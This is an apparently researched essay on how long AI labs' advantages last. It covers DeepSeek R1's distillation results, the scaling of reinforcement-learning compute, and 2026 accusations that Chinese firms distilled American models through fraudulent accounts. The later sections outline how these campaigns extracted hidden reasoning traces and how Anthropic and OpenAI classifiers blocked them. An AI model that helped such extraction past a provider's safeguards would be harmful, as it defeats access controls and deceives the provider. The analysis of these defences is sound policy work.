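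DeepSeek also tested what its recipe would do for a developer with a smaller model. It started with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, and trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 answers it had gathered while making R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

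| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

For a developer of this size, a strong model's answers were more useful than the method that had made the model strong. This supports OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning. But it is only one experiment, and a better-tuned reinforcement-learning run might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek also notes that it didn't try adding reinforcement learning after distillation, which could have further improved the distilled model.

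The 47.0% is also about 31 points below R1-Zero's 77.9%, although both models had reinforcement learning for about as many steps. Most of that gap probably comes from the base models. Computing power explains little of it, because V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, not many more than the Qwen model's 32 billion. R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek let it write longer answers in the last fifth of its training, so that may explain some of the gap.

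Reinforcement learning sometimes failed altogether with even smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Their answers got longer but also repetitive, and their AIME scores hardly moved. It worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that specialises in maths. After about 10,000 steps, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba post-trained itself. DeepSeek doesn't explain why one 7-billion-parameter model improved and the other didn't, but the most likely reason is the additional maths in Qwen2-Math-7B's pretraining.

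Distillation worked at every size DeepSeek tried. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 math exam, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. But the smallest model was well behind GPT-4o in science and in coding, where it scored 17% on LiveCodeBench to GPT-4o's 33%.

These small models reproduce o1's maths ability cheaply, but they rely almost entirely on earlier work. Alibaba and Meta had paid for the pretraining. About 600,000 of the 800,000 training examples were correct solutions that DeepSeek selected from several attempts at each question by an intermediate version of R1. Producing the examples cost only about $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour, but DeepSeek first had to train a model that could write them. None of the small models quite reached R1's maths score. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going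 beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Did DeepSeek rediscover the method?

Soon after R1 came out, press reports said that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek denied this to the *Nature* paper's referees, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. It conceded that the base model had been trained on web text that included AI-generated material. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but says they were not included on purpose.

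In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI contradicted DeepSeek. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek and five other companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024, that it targeted reasoning among other skills, and that DeepSeek used the results to train R1 and V3. They also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the extracted data. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

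The agencies' details about DeepSeek don't fit the January 2025 version of R1 very well. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled, and o1 is not among them. Most of the twelve, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may partly mean the later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model, and it is hard to see how copying GPT-4o, which solved 9% of the AIME, could have produced a model that solved 80%. The skills the agencies list are mostly ones like legal work, writing and question answering, and do not include maths.

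DeepSeek's denial is also limited to reasoning examples and to OpenAI. R1's fine-tuning data included about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some reused from V3's post-training, and the denial doesn't cover where they came from. Both accounts could therefore be largely true. DeepSeek may have used American models to improve R1's writing and general helpfulness, and still have worked out how to train reasoning on its own.

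R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek reproduced the method without copying o1's output. According to DeepSeek, the model had no reasoning examples to copy and learned from rewards alone. Its base model may already have picked up the habit of reasoning from AI-written text on the web, and DeepSeek says that the reasoning in its pretraining data gave reinforcement learning something to work with. To address this possibility, DeepSeek points to its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. That base model can't have seen o1's reasoning, and it still improved a great deal. The experiment shows that the method works without help from o1, but the model scored 22%, which isn't enough to show that the method would have reached o1's level.

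Outside researchers have mostly sided with DeepSeek on this narrower point. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American in 2025 that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had never been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested that it was probably good enough without them. Nothing specific in the accusations the agencies published a year later undermines those replications, so it seems more likely than not that DeepSeek worked out the reasoning method for itself, though it may have used borrowed data for other parts of R1.

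The dispute matters because it affects whether insiders can protect their advantage by keeping a model secret. If R1 had depended on answers from American models, a group that never let outsiders use its model could have withheld those answers. Secrecy can't stop rivals from rediscovering a method on their own, though it does deny them the hint that an announcement gives.

### What rivals still needed

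By the end of January 2025, OpenAI had lost its lead in competition maths. DeepSeek had matched o1 using chips it already had, and once it had built V3, the main training runs took less than twelve days. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so developers who could never have trained such a model could download it. By September it had been downloaded 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

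Four months is a poor estimate of how long such a secret lasts. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its real lead was longer. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, since it had already published GRPO and was finishing V3, which it released in December 2024. A rival without GRPO and a model like V3 would have taken longer, and one that had seen no announcement might not have tried the right approach.

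Every successful version of the method needed a strong base model. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute bring it out. A rival can learn the method from a paper but still needs a base model with that potential.

Training a good base model is expensive, but rivals can sometimes download one for free. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B, and Meta released the weights. An insider's base model is therefore an advantage only to the extent that it is better than the best one rivals can download. A lab with a much better unreleased base model can apply DeepSeek's published method to it and still end up with a better model than its rivals.

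Reasoning models also take more compute to run, and publishing the training method doesn't change that. On 366 problems from 2024 maths competitions, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 62% of them. GPT-4o generated an average of 711 tokens and solved 25%. Someone who downloads R1 gets the same model DeepSeek has, but needs about twelve times as many tokens to run it on these problems as they would with GPT-4o.

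## Reinforcement learning at large scale: a known method that takes compute to use

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero cheaply partly because it did little reinforcement learning. The run took about 100,000 chip-hours, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Frontier labs soon used far more. Citing the developers' announcements, Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A rival that knows the method but has only DeepSeek's 2025 compute budget may no longer achieve much with it.

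### The growing share of training compute

Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, but that compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If o3 used ten times as much as o1, its reinforcement learning may have come close to GPT-4o's entire pretraining. Even tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. That growth has to slow down, because once reinforcement learning takes half of a lab's training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

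In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, attributed the major gains of the preceding months to increased reinforcement-learning compute. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several big developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

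Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, reports second-hand that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post takes this as evidence that the same is true at frontier labs, but Cursor isn't a frontier lab, and a company that specialises in coding has more reason than most to use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning. The share of compute that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses on it could be quite different.

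### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, studied what a developer gains from this compute. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.6 million, which is little for Meta but a lot for a university group. For most of the study, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of about 53,000 maths questions, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test question 16 times, and its pass rate was the share of answers that were correct.

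After an initial jump, the pass rate rose with compute along an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and the exponent B determines how steeply the curve climbs.

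With an exponent of 1, a run that has reached the midpoint has achieved 1 / (1 + 1), or half, of the possible gain. A run with nine times as much compute has achieved 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 90%. Going from 50% to 90% of the gain therefore takes eight times as much compute as reaching the first 50%.

| Compute, in multiples of the midpoint | Share of possible gain, exponent 1 | Share of possible gain, exponent 2 |
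|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% |

The longest run lasted 100,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues predicted a ceiling of 64.5% from its first half, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. A fit to the whole run gave 65.5%, which is within the margin of about two points that they found by repeating a smaller run three times. The power law that researchers normally use for pretraining predicted a perfect score when fitted to the same first half.

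They made this forecast from an earlier part of the same run. Such forecasts let a developer compare recipes without running each to the end, but they don't show that a small model's results can be used to predict a large model's. The team tried individual changes in runs of about 4,000 hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then tested the combination in 16,000-hour runs and could again predict the second half of each run from the first.

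### Raising the ceiling and getting there sooner

Some choices in a training recipe change the performance ceiling, and others mainly change how much compute it takes to approach it. A rival can buy more chips to make up for lacking a trick that saves compute, but not for lacking one that raises the ceiling, at least with the same model and training questions.

The clearest example of a higher ceiling came from a fix for rounding errors. During training, one program generates answers while another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. The training algorithm compares these probabilities, so even small differences can seriously harm training. The Chinese company MiniMax had found that calculating the model's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers reduced these differences. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to their basic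 recipe, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

Suppose two labs start from a pass rate of 25% with an exponent of 1, and only one knows about the fix. That lab reaches 52% when it has made three-quarters of its possible gain, which takes three times the midpoint compute. The other lab never quite reaches 52%, however many chips it uses. But the fix can be explained in a sentence, so a single leak would remove the whole advantage.

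PipelineRL is a way of scheduling the work that mostly saves time. Some answers take much longer to write than others, and in a simple setup many chips sit idle until the last one is finished. PipelineRL keeps the chips busy and updates the model while it is still writing. Khatri and colleagues found that this made training much more efficient but barely changed the performance ceiling. *How to scale RL* (2025), an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, puts the throughput gain from such techniques at more than fourfold. A rival without them could get the same throughput with more than four times as many chips.

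When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from ScaleRL, most versions reached about the same ceiling. Even the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did help a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Because the components partly compensate for one another, a rival that knows most of a good recipe may do nearly as well as one that knows all of it. This makes it harder for an insider to protect a lead by keeping a single component secret.

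Other ways of raising the ceiling need compute as well as knowledge. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but raised the ceiling. Larger batches, in which the model attempts more questions before each update, had the same effect. The larger Scout model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer that tests these options with little compute may choose the wrong ones, since shorter answers and smaller batches look better early on. Disclosure would correct this mistake, but a developer without enough compute to train for longer would still be right to use shorter answers and smaller batches.

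For a fixed model and set of questions, a lab's lead over a rival shrinks as both approach the ceiling. Suppose two labs both know the full recipe, with a starting pass rate of 25%, a ceiling of 61% and an exponent of 1. If the rival has just enough compute to get halfway from the starting rate to the ceiling, and the insider's lab has nine times as much, they score 43% and 57%. If both triple their compute, they score 52% and 60%, so the gap falls from 14 points to 8 although the insider's lab still has nine times as much compute. To keep its lead, the insider's lab has to raise the ceiling again, perhaps with a larger model or harder questions.

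It is still uncertain how firm the ceilings are. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fitted almost equally well over the first 200 training steps. When the team continued to step 350, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler rule, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts for maths held up well to about twice the original compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports steady gains consistent with the simpler rule, including on tasks the model hadn't seen in training.

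A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so the simpler rule must fail eventually. While it holds, a rival can make up for missing knowledge by using much more compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a rival whose recipe leaves it 9 points behind needs about eight times as much (10^0.9) to catch up.

Thirteen months after OpenAI announced o1, Khatri and colleagues assembled ScaleRL entirely from techniques that other groups had already published. Lambert thinks that most of the key ideas are public, but that open research groups lack the resources to combine them properly. He believes the well-kept secret is how to find the tricks that suit a particular model and dataset, and he expects that knowledge to leak out, as it has before. A rival would then still need a strong base model, enough chips to train it at length, and suitable training tasks.

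### What practice tasks cost

Maths questions cost almost nothing to write or check, but training an agent to use software requires more elaborate environments, such as a working copy of a website in which a program can check whether the agent placed the right order. According to Kourabi and Patel, such a replica costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, which is modest for a frontier lab.

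The whole collection of environments costs far more. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Rivals can hire the same suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies in the business. Rivals would still need the money, and they would have to wait for the suppliers to build their orders.

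Running the tasks also takes compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400, or $480 per run. Mechanize sells environments and uses the figure to argue that labs should pay more for them, so it has an interest in a high number. It also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would reduce the cost to $120 per run. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. One reader objected that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

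Longer tasks make reinforcement learning much more expensive, even with the same algorithm. At $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers cost about 4 cents each. Mechanize's figures give $7.50 per attempt at an agent task, nearly 200 times as much. Some of the difference may come from Mechanize using something like a retail price for tokens, but most of it comes from the length of the task. DeepSeek trained on about 80,000 reasoning questions. At $480 per task, one pass through that many agent tasks would cost $38 million.

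Long attempts also teach a model little for the compute they use. As Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or a million. Epoch AI replied that there is little public data on the question, and that labs have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3. If those improvements remain secret, outsiders probably overestimate how much compute the training takes.

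A rival can at least reuse its tasks. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a smaller set of maths questions up to 25 times worked about as well as using up to 25 times as many questions once each. At 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, learning those particular questions at the expense of its performance on new ones. But training on maths hardly improved the models' coding or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A developer that wants a model to be good at many kinds of work probably needs practice tasks for most of them.

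### Does the gain grow with scale?

DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning failed on two small models, but other results suggest that the method has no simple minimum model size. Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved smoothly for 100,000 chip-hours, and much smaller models can learn a narrow subject. The method requires a model that gets some answers right to begin with, and a small model can do this if its pretraining is good enough or the tasks are easy enough.

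*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the benefit grows with scale. The team used chess because it made it practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute generally raised the score more when the model had seen more games in pretraining.

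They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A developer with little compute should therefore use nearly all of it for pretraining, while one with more compute benefits more from reinforcement learning. If language models behave the same way, publishing a better method of reinforcement learning would help large labs most, as publishing the Transformer did.

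The team found a similar relationship in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths. They saved copies of it at 14 points in pretraining, and the copies pretrained on more text improved faster under reinforcement learning. But they tested only one language model, and both experiments were tiny by frontier standards.

Tan and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models across a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion. With less compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. They found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models. A rival with a good medium-sized model might therefore train it almost as efficiently as a lab trains a bigger one, though the bigger model would usually start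 from a higher score.

Results from one task may not carry over to another. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two games and successfully predicted results at up to 100 times the compute of their small experiments. The best model size grew overall with the compute budget in both games, but in one it shrank for a while before growing again. The team argues that reliable scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

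Nobody has yet published a clean measurement of how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. The gain is harder to measure than the Transformer's was, because researchers would have to find how much extra pretraining could replace the reinforcement learning, and for some scores perhaps no amount would be enough. Forethought thinks the method is probably scale-dependent but calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because data selection and earlier training stages also affect the result. It adds that reinforcement learning probably matters most for tasks unlike those in training, and that there is no clear public way to measure this.

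## The distillation campaigns: copying a model through its answers

A rival can distil a lab's model by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires access to the lab's model, but doesn't reveal its weights or how the lab trained it. DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when a 32-billion-parameter model learned more maths from R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale.

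### How a model learns from another's answers

The weaker model is usually called the student and the stronger one the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher questions, saves the replies and trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time. This is the same exercise as pretraining, with better text. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

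Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, while one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different.

This explains why reasoning traces, the working a model writes before it answers, are more useful for training a student than the answers. The answer to a competition maths problem may be a single number, from which the student can learn almost nothing about how to find it. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and training corrects the student's prediction of each one, including those where the teacher corrects a mistake and starts again. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation can also teach the student to solve problems on which all its own attempts fail.

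In Anthropic's tests, reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student trained on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, which means it failed on about 44% more problems. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security work.

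Summaries may protect a model less well than those figures suggest. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test the student right after distillation, whereas a real copier would keep training it. When reinforcement learning was added, students trained on easily obtainable data improved as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. A copier with enough compute for that extra stage can therefore make do with worse data.

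A teacher model can also help without being imitated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, lists three other uses: inventing new practice tasks, cleaning training data and grading the student's work. Grading matters most where a simple program can't check the answer. Any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a whole codebase has been correctly translated into another programming language.

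### What the companies took

The first detailed accusation came in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it also accused Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges in a little over six weeks, according to an October tally by the think tank SCSP, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

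Exchanges vary in length, so tokens are a better measure. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the ranges in the third column.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, roughly | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
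| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. MiniMax took at least 20 times that much. But even Alibaba's total is small compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so the copied answers are mainly useful for post-training.

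It was also cheap. Lambert estimates the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens and treats DeepSeek's share as negligible. Claude Opus 4.8 was later listed at $25 per million output tokens, and at that price 400 billion tokens would cost $10 million. Anthropic or its cloud providers owned the chips that produced the tokens, and Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone who can't get enough chips.

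The figures come from Anthropic, and SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. However, it attributed each of the February campaigns with "high confidence" and says that other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named those four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies allege that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model.

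On 30 September OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company had found a campaign, going back to the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning for them, without breaking into OpenAI's systems or reaching stored conversations.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Kimi K3 is the most important test of these accusations because it performed so well. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. Taboga reports that it tied for third with Claude Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects.

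China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations on 9 September. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. American labs do routinely distill their own models. Anthropic calls the method legitimate but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the copying by competitors.

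Moonshot's answer was more specific. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, quotes the company as saying that K3's leap came from its own architecture. 佘 lists a new optimizer, a more efficient form of attention, a change to how information passes between layers and a new mixture-of-experts design, and argues that Moonshot could not have got any of these by copying a model's answers. That is right, because a model's answers don't reveal its architecture. But better architecture mostly helps pretraining, and the agencies' allegation fits post-training better, so Moonshot's reply doesn't really contradict it.

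The dates also limit what Fable 5 can have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot can hardly have pretrained a model of that size in that time, so it must have added any Fable 5 data late in training. Older American models had more time to contribute, and the agencies list more than a dozen that they say Moonshot had distilled since mid-2025.

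Experts disagree about how much distillation helped. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not have run these campaigns without some benefit, and that China's small industry for expert-written data and practice tasks suggests they needed a substitute. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that distillation was useful, not how much it helped.

Lambert doubts that it was crucial. He notes that another model's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that getting any benefit from them is a research problem. His main argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and Lambert points out that another model's attempts can't replace them. A copier can borrow tasks and grades, but it still has to produce the attempts on its own chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026),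 from the trade group Frontier Model Forum, likewise says that the result depends on both how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training.

Comparing scores over time doesn't settle whether the campaigns helped Chinese models catch up. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap had nearly closed within months of the earliest campaigns the agencies describe, and it widened while the campaigns continued, though it might have widened more without them. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation."

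Training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would cleanly show how much distillation helped. Only Moonshot has the base model and the data to do this for K3, and CNAS estimates that the comparison would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. On the evidence so far, distillation probably saved Moonshot months of work on coding and agent skills, but a company could not have made K3 from the same data without a very strong base model and a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

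K3 also showed that a good model is worth little without the chips to run it. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. K3 generated about 33 tokens a second, less than half as fast as Fable 5. Taboga notes that it also used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests.

### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 12 October that it had greatly reduced the copying. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) cites early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data than before. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Reuters, 2026) specifies that this reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

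Anthropic restricted what customers can do with a model's stored reasoning, added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, began charging for blocked requests, and closed tens of thousands of accounts. The company told customers that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which reportedly ran to trillions of tokens. That is several times Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, so either the copying grew quickly or the estimate missed most of it.

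OpenAI reports a similar improvement. According to O'Shei, a software developer, attacks designed to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for that reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

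Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and its figure covers reasoning but not ordinary answers. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a copier can reconstruct much of what it needs from ordinary answers. Distillers can also move to a model with weaker protection, as Anthropic warns. GPT-6 Astra could have been such a model for most of September and October.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, is the first evidence of how much the defences matter. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. 佘 takes this as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot made the improvement after Anthropic tightened its defences.

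It is weaker evidence than that. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more post-training. Moonshot could have gathered the data for that extra training before the first of Anthropic's new restrictions took effect at the end of August, or taken it from another company's model. If the defences work, the effect should show up in models that Chinese companies train from scratch in 2027.

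### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best estimate of the current gap comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026. Raschka used a version of the Artificial Analysis scores designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he measured the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public.

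| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

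The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it depends partly on the date of measurement. It also includes any delay between a model becoming available and its weights being released. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October, when the model was 52 days behind.

Ergo's position suggests that chips don't decide everything. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses but still trails Moonshot, whose access to chips the US government restricts. Distillation might explain part of the difference, but so might Moonshot's engineering or how much each company cares about having the best open model.

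Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on ones with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and Lambert thinks the way Chinese labs treat benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer than they are. The post is older than Raschka's figures, but if the ratio between the two lags still holds, K3.1 Pro is really about six months behind.

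All these measures count from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and for an insider this is the most important omission. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the sale date, the insider has had a six-month lead over anyone relying on open weights. But an insider's nearest rivals are usually other closed labs, which can be much closer. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the same score.

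### Before and after release

Distillation needs the teacher model's outputs, so outsiders can't distill a model that only the lab can use. Once the lab sells access, they can start almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A group that kept its model private would therefore be safe from this kind of copying, even if everyone knew what the model could do. It could probably also publish reports or software written by the model without helping rivals much. DeepSeek chose the questions for its 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers barely enough for a serious experiment. A few hundred finished documents, without the model's reasoning, would teach a rival far less.

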